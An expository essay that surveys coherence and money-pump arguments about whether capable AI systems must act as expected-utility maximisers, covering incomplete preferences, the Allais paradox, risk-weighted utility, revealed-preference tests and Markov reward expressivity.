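Yudkowsky answered Thornley by proposing to swap any two options between which the agent has no preference, in whichever direction would complete a money pump. He thought an agent with no preference would not object. But under Thornley's rule, the agent objects to exactly the swap that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, is not dominated, and still cannot be viewed as an expected-utility maximiser. He complained that it would be too easy to point to a rock and say that nothing can dominate it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. On that description, the rock passes the coherence test and cannot be money-pumped.

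The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had earlier held that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, and now argues that systems which have them will tend to complete them. The example is a pair of people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and swap it only when both prefer the new topping. Three of their toppings have these utilities:

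| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. As a pair, they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings, so they may miss a chance to trade from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

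Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up one of these vetoes with some probability. They set the two probabilities so that their overall chance of getting anchovy stays the same. Suppose the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. John's expected utility rises by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, and David's by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that the incentive disappears only when a utility function can represent the system's preferences.

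The argument is a sketch with several acknowledged weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They must also agree about which offers are likely, and they may need to revise the contract as they learn more.

Thornley answers that the loss comes from the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can refuse any sequence of trades that leads to something strictly worse than another available sequence. If it knows that pepperoni will follow, it accepts anchovy on the way and needs no contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A far-sighted designer might still have reason to complete a short-sighted system's preferences, but the original argument was supposed to show that capable agents would become coherent by themselves.

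Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley would have them treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery and compare lotteries, but philosophers disagree about how agents with gaps in their preferences should do that. Suppose one gamble yields the egg on heads and the album on tails, and another yields the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The second seems plainly better because it offers the same chances of better prizes. Yet however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the prizes the two gambles yield. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that the agent must prefer the second gamble. On that principle, an agent can have gaps between prizes and still face constraints on how it chooses between gambles.

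Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes the case for incomplete preferences more formal. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The egg-and-album pump threatens only opportunism. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It chooses among the plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage.

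Petersen proves that planning agents who follow this rule are opportunistic, as long as their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The preferences don't have to be fully transitive. The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards from its last choice, the result holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

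Petersen argues that such an agent does not slowly become an expected-utility maximiser if it can foresee the choices it may face, even though each option it rejects limits its later choices. When unforeseen options appear, some gaps in its preferences may effectively close. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, its choice always remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

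Wentworth was not satisfied, because the agent still picks a plan first and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares it to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it might walk the other way next time. A single run of behaviour may therefore fit a utility function even if the system's preferences are incomplete. To detect this, an observer would have to offer the same choices repeatedly and vary them slightly.

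Thornley's case against the first premise is strong. A system with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, but it can still avoid every loss it could foresee. The replies show, however, that this requires memory, foresight and a suitable rule for comparing gambles, and many systems will lack at least one of these.

### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

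Bales is less worried about completeness, and suspects that the money pump argument for it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. He rejects the first premise because of continuity. Gustafsson offers an argument for continuity, but it involves no guaranteed loss, so Bales calls it only a "quasi-exploitability" argument.

The argument for continuity concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose A minus a penny is still better than B. The agent will then pay a penny to swap a gamble between A and C for a guaranteed A, whether the risk of C is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets a real reduction in risk for its penny, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss, even if the payment may seem excessive. Bales thinks an advanced AI might well be like this if, for example,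 its designers had made it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The threat of a guaranteed loss therefore does not establish continuity, though one can still keep it as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a weaker theory.

Bales also doubts the premise that capable systems avoid dominated strategies. Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms presumably keep majority voting because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring more coherence. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because simple preferences are easier to keep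 consistent.

Immunity to money pumps has limited benefit. A system loses nothing to an exploitable preference until someone discovers it, wants to use it, and can offer the right trades. Such a person could also cheat a perfectly coherent system with false information, or profit by knowing the stock market better than it does.

The drawbacks of removing a cycle may be larger. Developers could use the same effort to improve the system in other ways. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the system distinguishes many possible states of the world. An AI system that trains its own successor may have a further reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might instead prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider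 a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He allows that development may push AI systems towards approximate coherence, especially in situations that they often face or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He adds that if utilities can attach to whole histories, one can't use the argument's conclusion to predict what a system will do without restricting its utility function.

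### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace had already defended the weaker claim that incoherence creates an incentive to change. The agent may reform its own preferences, its designers may select for coherence, or coherent competitors may do better.

Grace thinks this pressure depends on a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. An assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with added morning classes for $7, and then save $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a more restricted membership than the one it first bought for $5. Some utility function fits these purchases, since the assistant might simply like agreeing to offers. But if it really wants a good membership and more money for its user, and weighs the two inconsistently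 between offers, it has a reason to change.

Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed as well as more coherent. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, rather than acquire an elaborate desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively.

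Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect its inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to matter, respond by wanting to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Nobody knows how strong the resulting pressure is. Grace observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though computers may change much faster. The weaker claim that incoherent agents face some pressure to become coherent survives the objections of Thornley and Bales, because it does not require every incoherent system to lose money or every capable one to be coherent.

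### What success would show about agency

Even if the original argument worked and every sufficiently capable AI system were coherent, it would not follow that every coherent system is an agent. A rock described as indifferent to everything would still be coherent. It also would not follow that every agent is coherent, because the argument concerns only systems capable enough to avoid predictable losses, and less capable agents could keep incurring them.

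Money pump arguments also rely on much of what a definition of agency should explain. We can say that the pizza buyer has lost out only if we already regard them as someone who has preferences and acts on them. AI Impacts likewise says explicitly that coherence arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their choices might thwart. Before trying to pump a thermostat, we would have to decide whether it prefers 20°C to 18°C or merely switches a heater on and off, and the argument provides no way to decide this.

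A successful argument would still be useful for testing AI systems for coherence. The most capable agents would pass the test, so if a system kept accepting avoidable losses, that would be evidence that it was not one of them. But failing the test would not show that a system isn't an agent, since the pizza buyer fails it with every round of swaps and is still an agent.

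## Agents that violate the axioms, and weaker standards of coherence

Real people break the axioms too, and they are still agents. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between options A and B and the other between C and D. We can picture each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
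|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a fortune, and also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is much larger. No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

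0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. As the table shows, tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so independence requires the chooser to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

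How often people choose this way depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the finding is fragile. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars, 44% of participants showed Allais's pattern and 7% showed the reverse pattern (B and C), which also violates expected utility. When Conlisk presented the lotteries in three steps, total violations fell from 50% to 28%. In another laboratory experiment, with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 students violated the theory. But the lowest violation rate among the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues list was still 5%.

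This fragility helps economists who use expected utility to describe behaviour, but it is a problem for anyone who uses expected utility to define agency, because their definition implies that rewording a question can turn people into agents, which is presumably false.

### Mistakes, ideals and degrees

A defender of the definition might say that people are imperfect agents, who break the axioms by mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices conflicted with the axioms they had selected. Participants selected the standard axioms 85% of the time and rules that contradicted those axioms 10% of the time. Many then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms.

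*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each axiom separately. People treated violations of transitivity as mistakes, and also violations of the rule that an option they reject should not affect their choice among the others. The reanalysis found no evidence that they treated violations of independence (the axiom that Allais's choosers break) as mistakes, though they may just have found these violations harder to notice.

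Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design so that participants could see what each choice might make them regret. In one problem, the first lottery has a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, while the second has a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9. The first has better odds, but a single random number determines both outcomes, and there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to choose the second.

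Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as intentional if people kept their choices and did not endorse the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of these intentionally violated at least one axiom. It would be odd to deny that these people are agents just because they acted on a reason that the theory does not recognise.

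Even when a violation is a mistake, calling it one assumes that the person was trying to do something else. Defining an agent as a system whose choices would be coherent after reflection would still exclude people who reflect and then stand by their violations. It is also unclear how to apply this definition to a chess network that cannot reconsider its moves.

Another reply is that coherence is only an ideal for agents. On this view, people can fall short of the ideal and still be agents, but the ideal does not tell us which things are agents, just as a standard of good driving does not tell us what a driver is.

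The most promising reply is that coherence comes in degrees, and people are coherent enough to count as agents. A definition based on this reply must specify which axioms matter, how to measure violations, and how many violations a system may commit.

### Several utility functions at once

Dropping an axiom can only admit more systems, so a weaker standard still admits the rock described as indifferent to everything. At best, it also admits more of the real agents.

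One can drop completeness and keep transitivity, independence and continuity. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replace the single utility function with a set U of them. They prove that preferences satisfy the remaining axioms if and only if there is a set U such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

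One option is therefore at least as preferred as another only if every function ranks it at least as high. The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes and for many infinite ones.

Two functions are enough for the person who cannot choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album:

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 1 | 2 |
| Egg plus a dollar | 1.1 | 2.1 |
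| Album | 2 | 1 |
| Album plus a dollar | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Both functions score the egg higher with a dollar added, but only one scores the album above the egg, with or without the dollar. Unanimity also explains why the person should prefer a gamble when each prize comes with an extra dollar. An even chance of the egg or the album scores 1.5 on both functions, and adding a dollar to each prize raises this to 1.6.

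In 1962, Robert Aumann instead looked for a single function that respects every preference the agent does have. Adding the two columns produces such a function. It gives the egg and the album 3 each, and 3.2 with the extra dollar. But it also ranks the egg plus a dollar above the plain album, a preference the person does not have. Dubra and colleagues point out that one cannot recover the original preferences from Aumann's function. An observer who finds a single utility function that never contradicts a system's preferences may therefore have missed gaps in them.

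In an earlier essay, which *Why Not Subagents?* summarises and partly retracts, Wentworth argued that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. His main example was a financial market. Traders with their own utility functions exchange goods only when both sides gain, and the market's next move depends on its past trades as well as its current holdings, so no single utility function over those holdings describes it. The market meets only the weaker standard until the traders complete its preferences by contract, as Wentworth now expects them to.

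Dropping completeness admits people with preferential gaps, partnerships that act only by consensus, and perhaps a language-model agent that acts only when its operator's and its user's instructions agree. It also admits markets, though many people would call only the traders agents. A system can behave like a committee without having parts that correspond to the members. People who choose as in the Allais paradox remain excluded, because the standard still requires independence.

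### Giving risk its own weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak weakens independence instead. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she illustrates her theory with someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of utility 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser joins it.

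We can also calculate this number in steps. The start-up guarantees utility 1, offers a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of a final 1. This gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. Buchak allows people to give these chances more or less weight than their probabilities. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

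REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed over i from 2 to n.

The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which reduces the start-up's value to 3.10, so this person takes the stable job.

The same risk function fits Allais's choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, winning 100 million has 1 and winning 500 million has 2, the four options come out as

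- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

so A beats B and D beats C. Under ordinary expected utility, these utilities would make B better than A, by 1.09 to 1.

Buchak argues that such people have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them. Her theory has its own representation theorem, whose axioms are strictly weaker than those of expected utility. It admits every expected-utility maximiser and many Allais choosers, but still excludes people whose preferences run in a circle or have gaps. One could go further and drop independence altogether. *On The Independence Axiom* notes that the other axioms still give a consistent numerical ranking of lotteries, but the numbers no longer have to be expected utilities.

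Some defenders of expected utility prefer to remove the contradiction by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is more disappointing than losing an ordinary gamble, so it might count as a different outcome with a lower utility. But if one can add outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit the axioms, no choice can violate them. Buchak denies that her theory is just expected utility with more complex outcomes.

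### Limits on computation

A different way to weaken the standard is to ask only that a system do as well as it can with limited time, memory and computing power. Researchers call this bounded rationality. In the model of *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, a system starts from default probabilities p₀ for its actions and pays a cost for departing from them. It chooses the probabilities p that maximise

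Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)), summed over the actions a,

where β measures its resources. Suppose taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, leaving it has 4, and the default is to do each half of the time. With β = 1 the walker takes the umbrella 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

This model still assumes a complete ranking of the actions, but does not require every choice to follow it. Some choices may form a cycle by chance. Tired or hurried people can therefore meet this standard, as can chess programs that miss the best move because they have too little time to search.

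Beliefs need a similar allowance. Logic determines whether a particular large number is prime, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would give the claim that it is prime a probability of 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't finished checking might reasonably say 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 to require only that no computable trading strategy can earn unbounded profits by betting against the reasoner (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

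These standards are only as strict as the limits one assumes. As β approaches zero, the best a system can do is follow its defaults, whatever the utilities are. A rock whose default is to stay put would be doing as well as it can with no computing power. To avoid this, one has to establish a system's limits from how it works, not adjust them until its behaviour looks optimal.

### Measuring coherence from purchases

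The economist Sydney Afriat found a way in 1967 to test a finite list of actual choices, so nobody has to supply a ranking of every lottery. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

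On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2, so they seem to prefer each basket to the other. No utility function that values additional food fits both purchases. If the shopper had bought 2 apples and 6 loaves on the second day, there would be no conflict, because that basket would have cost $14 on the first day.

Basket x is revealed preferred to basket y if the shopper bought x when they could afford y, or if a chain of such choices links x to y. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y whenever the shopper bought y. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of every good.

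Afriat also provided an index of how far choices fall short of consistency. It multiplies every budget by a factor e to work out what the shopper could have afforded, and the score is the largest e for which the conflicts disappear. Fully consistent choices score 1. The shopper with the two inconsistent purchases scores 0.8, because when each budget shrinks to $8, the other basket no longer costs less than the budget.

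Andrews proposes using such measures to train language models. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, record the model's answers and penalise incoherence, without needing to know the right answers. The penalty for inconsistent purchases is 1 minus Afriat's index. The penalty for incoherent beliefs is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The person who gives heads 60% and tails 70% would incur a penalty of 0.15, because a bettor who stakes 50 cents against each side wins 15 cents whichever way the coin lands. A third penalty covers beliefs and preferences together, using choices of investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. It builds on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which shows when a finite set of such choices fits subjective expected utility with a concave utility function.

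Each penalty is zero exactly when some objective, some set of probabilities, or both together can rationalise the answers. Andrews also proposes describing the same problem in different words and counting a changed answer as a violation. The paper is a proposal and reports no training experiment.

Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective a model pursues, so developers would still need other training signals. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and all of them might be terrible. This also matters for defining agency, because a developer could reduce the penalty to zero on thousands of grocery problems and might get only consistent answers about groceries, without giving the model any particular goal.

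### How much incoherence is too much?

If an agent must have a perfect score, the definition excludes the shopper and most other people. Any lower cut-off needs a justification, and Afriat's index doesn't provide one, because the score depends on the prices as well as the shopper. Suppose the shopper buys the same two baskets, but the more expensive food costs $1.10 and the cheaper one $1. Their choices are still inconsistent, but the other day's basket now costs $6.20 out of a budget of $6.40, so they score 0.97 instead of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.9, they would count as an agent at these prices but not at the original ones.

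The number of choices also matters, because a single purchase can't be inconsistent and a few purchases are unlikely to conflict. Andrews similarly notes that GPT-3.5's average score above 0.997 came from a limited number of problems with two goods. The index also reflects only the worst conflict, so one serious lapse in a thousand purchases can lower the score as much as a lapse every week.

It may be better to compare a system with a baseline. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* takes the probability that near-optimal pursuit of a randomly chosen reward function would produce a given policy, and divides it by the probability of picking that policy at random from all policies. A ratio above 1 is evidence for pursuit of a reward function over random selection. This makes 1 a less arbitrary dividing line, but the ratio depends on how one samples the reward functions.

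A defender could accept a vague boundary, since many useful concepts have one. The harder problem is that coherence can rank a one-line program above the shopper. A program that always spends its whole budget on bread scores a perfect 1 at any prices, because its purchases maximise the amount of bread, while the shopper scores 0.8. Any cut-off that counts the shopper as an agent also counts the program, and a cut-off between their scores counts only the program.

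## The objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function

The program that buys only bread gets a perfect score because an observer can credit it with wanting bread and nothing else. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an observer can find a suitable utility function for any behaviour. He was responding to the worry that advanced AI systems would be dangerous because they would look like expected-utility maximisers. If everything looks like one, the description gives no reason to worry about AI systems in particular, and it can't distinguish agents from other things.

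### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy π that picks a definite action after every history. At each step, let the utility of taking action a after history h be

u(h, a) = 1 if π takes a after h, and 0 otherwise,

and let the utility of a whole course of events be the sum over its steps.

Suppose every course of events lasts T steps. A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its total is T. No step is worth more than 1, so no policy can do better, and π maximises expected utility. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π has an expected utility below T. The proof doesn't use the probabilities of the observations, so it holds whatever the system believes about its environment.

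If π chooses at random, the observer can give utility 1 to every action π might take. Then π is still optimal, but so is a policy that always takes just one of those actions.

The proof needs a repair when actions can make an episode longer. Suppose π immediately presses a button that ends the episode, scoring 1, but would continue for five more steps if the button had been skipped. A system that skips the button and then does whatever π would do scores 0 + 5 = 5, so π is no longer optimal. We can repair the proof by giving no further utility after the first departure from π. Another policy then scores the same as π until it departs and gets nothing afterwards, while π gets at least 1 more, so π is optimal again.

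Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used a similar construction for another purpose, to show that if a system can behave safely at all, some reward function makes safe behaviour optimal. Their example rewards the system every few steps if and only if its whole history so far belongs to the set of safe histories.

Shah applies the construction to a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator. Each twitch the robot actually makes scores 1 and any departure scores 0, so the robot is a perfect maximiser. One of Shah's readers replied that such a robot could still be dangerous, since it might gather resources to avoid breaking down and having to stop twitching. A machine built to twitch as many times as possible might do that, but the random robot does nothing to protect its future twitches, and stopping to recharge would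 score 0 because it departs from what the robot actually does.

On Shah's description, a rock maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to staying put when nothing pushes it, 1 to rolling when something does, and less to anything else. The rock therefore strictly prefers what it does to every alternative. Thornley describes a rock as indifferent between all options, which fits its behaviour equally well.

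Thornley's kind of description also works for any system. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. If the reward is the same in every state, all policies earn the same total over a fixed number of steps, so every policy is optimal. If the number of steps can vary, a reward of zero everywhere has the same effect, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They address it by choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out constant rewards but not Shah's function, which penalises every departure from the observed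 behaviour.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Philosophers had already found a version of this problem in the axioms. John Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular.

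Maurice can explain that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative was a climb, but not if the alternative was Rome. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and his ranking is consistent:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. climbing
4. staying at home after turning down a climb.

Philosophers call this fine individuation of outcomes. Dreier warns in *Rational preference* that two options offered on different occasions always differ in some way, so no series of choices could prove that someone's preferences are intransitive. We also cannot test Maurice's ranking of the two ways of staying at home by offering him both, because each depends on what else was on offer.

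Broome answers by treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The fact that one outcome involves cowardice may justify such a preference, but a difference in the exact position of the leaves outside presumably doesn't. This requires a standard for what it is reasonable to care about, and part of the appeal of coherence was that it let people want anything. Dreier would instead ask people whether they had been drawing the distinction, but a thermostat can't answer that question.

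### Choices made at different times

Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that money pumps do not avoid this difficulty, even though an observer can watch the victim lose money. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern a person's preferences at a single time, among outcomes of which only one will happen. An observer of a system's behaviour sees choices made at different times, and must decide what counts as an outcome before applying the axioms.

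Ngo considers a traveller like Omohundro's, who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip through San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. If an outcome is defined as a complete course of events, this traveller may prefer those that include a round trip. On this definition, no series of choices could be incoherent.

If an outcome is instead the state of the world at a moment, the traveller has paid $150 to get back to the same place. But no coherence theorem requires the traveller to keep the same utility function throughout the trip, although Ngo expects very capable AI systems to do so. The traveller's state has also changed, since they are a little older and can remember the trip. We can call the trip incoherent only if we ignore these differences, which the axioms don't require.

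Restricting utility to momentary states also excludes some ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment when the state of the world shows whether they succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

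Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of an outcome but still accepts the broad argument. Because of that argument, Ngo gives up on predicting behaviour from formal coherence and instead uses goal-directedness, which is an openly subjective notion.

### Limiting utility to outcomes

Defenders of coherence can reply that we should consider what a system would do in other situations, as well as what it did. Shah agrees that this information can give the claim some content. But it must be combined with a limit on what the utility function may depend on, because Shah's construction already covers every possible history.

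An example from the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that what we can infer about preferences depends on both how many choices we see and what utility can depend on. A building has a front door and a side door, and a visitor who enters by either can go on to prize room A or prize room B. The visitor goes to A from the front door and B from the side door. If we see only one visit, we can suppose that the visitor prefers the room they chose. If we see both, and utility depends only on the room, the visitor must be indifferent between the rooms. But if utility can also depend on the route, the visitor may prefer walking straight ahead, which would explain both choices.

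Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes this precise in a simple setting. A system moves between states and can always observe its current state. Its action completely determines the next state, and its policy may depend on the current state and the time. Only the state at the final time T has any value.

In this setting, some policies are optimal only if all the final states have equal value. Suppose, for example, that Ngo's traveller can stay put or move to either of the other two cities each day, and that only the final city matters. The traveller's policy is to always go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco.

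- On the last day, a traveller in San Francisco could end up anywhere and chooses San Jose, so San Jose must be worth at least as much as the other two.
- A traveller in San Jose chooses Berkeley, so Berkeley must be worth at least as much as the others.
- A traveller in Berkeley chooses San Francisco, so San Francisco must be too.

All three cities must therefore be worth the same. Wentworth and Lorell's own example, a policy that could go anywhere but always stays where it is, fails for the same reason.

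The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the system can still reach from it. Suppose the policy moves from one state to A when it could have moved to B, and at the same time step moves from another state to B when it could have moved to A. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have equal value. Otherwise, the final states fall into at least two groups that can be ranked without contradiction, and the policy is optimal for values that follow this ranking.

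It doesn't exclude the rock, though. The policy of always staying put fails because it turns down other places. A rock has no other places to choose from, so its behaviour creates no equalities and is compatible with any values for its final position.

The result also depends on what the final state includes. If each trip costs $50 and the final state includes the traveller's money, the circular policy is optimal for someone who wants to end up as poor as possible. We can call the traveller incoherent only if we leave money out of the state or assume that the traveller prefers to have more of it.

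Wentworth and Lorell accept that their result depends on giving no value to earlier steps. If an observer could choose rewards for those steps freely, any policy would again be optimal for some rewards. They consider Shah's objection misleading because they think coherence has always meant maximising utility over something specific. They find coherence most informative about systems that work towards states far in the future. Their proof extends to policies that are only approximately optimal, but it doesn't hold if the system can't observe the whole state, and real agents usually can't.

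A critic in the discussion objected that the restriction assumes most of what coherence arguments were supposed to establish, and asked why an advanced AI system should care about final states. Wentworth answered that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising utility over distant things. The critic doubted that long-term plans and some preferences about resources are enough to make a system a maximiser. The restriction also leaves out agents whose aims concern their own conduct, such as someone who wants never to tell a lie.

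### Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

A weaker restriction lets utility accumulate step by step, but the amount added at each step can't depend on earlier steps. In reinforcement learning, a reward of this kind is called a Markov reward, and it usually depends only on the current state and the action the system takes in it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express.

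Their simplest failure involves two states and two actions. Suppose a system moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and presses one button per visit. The task is to always press one button in the first room and the other in the second. Write LR for the policy of pressing left in the first room and right in the second. LR and RL are acceptable, but LL and RR are not.

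Let the rewards in the second room be y(L) for left and y(R) for right. LR and LL earn the same in the first room, so LR can beat LL only if

y(R) > y(L).

RL and RR also earn the same in the first room, so RL can beat RR only if

y(L) > y(R).

No Markov reward makes the two acceptable policies better than the two unacceptable ones, because it would have to meet two contradictory conditions. Abel and colleagues note that discounting later rewards differently, or changing how the actions move the system between the states, doesn't help. Markov rewards also can't capture the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

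*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be specified by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then going north in some states and east in others must be optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

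Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. Markov rewards could express fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The restriction therefore rules out some sets of policies, but it doesn't help much with the four test cases because it doesn't exclude any single policy that ignores the past. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others makes it the only optimal policy. The rock, the thermostat and a chess network that sees only the current position all pass this way. The language-model agent is the most plausible agent of the four, but it is also the most likely to fail, because it may act differently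 in the same situation depending on what it has read or done before.

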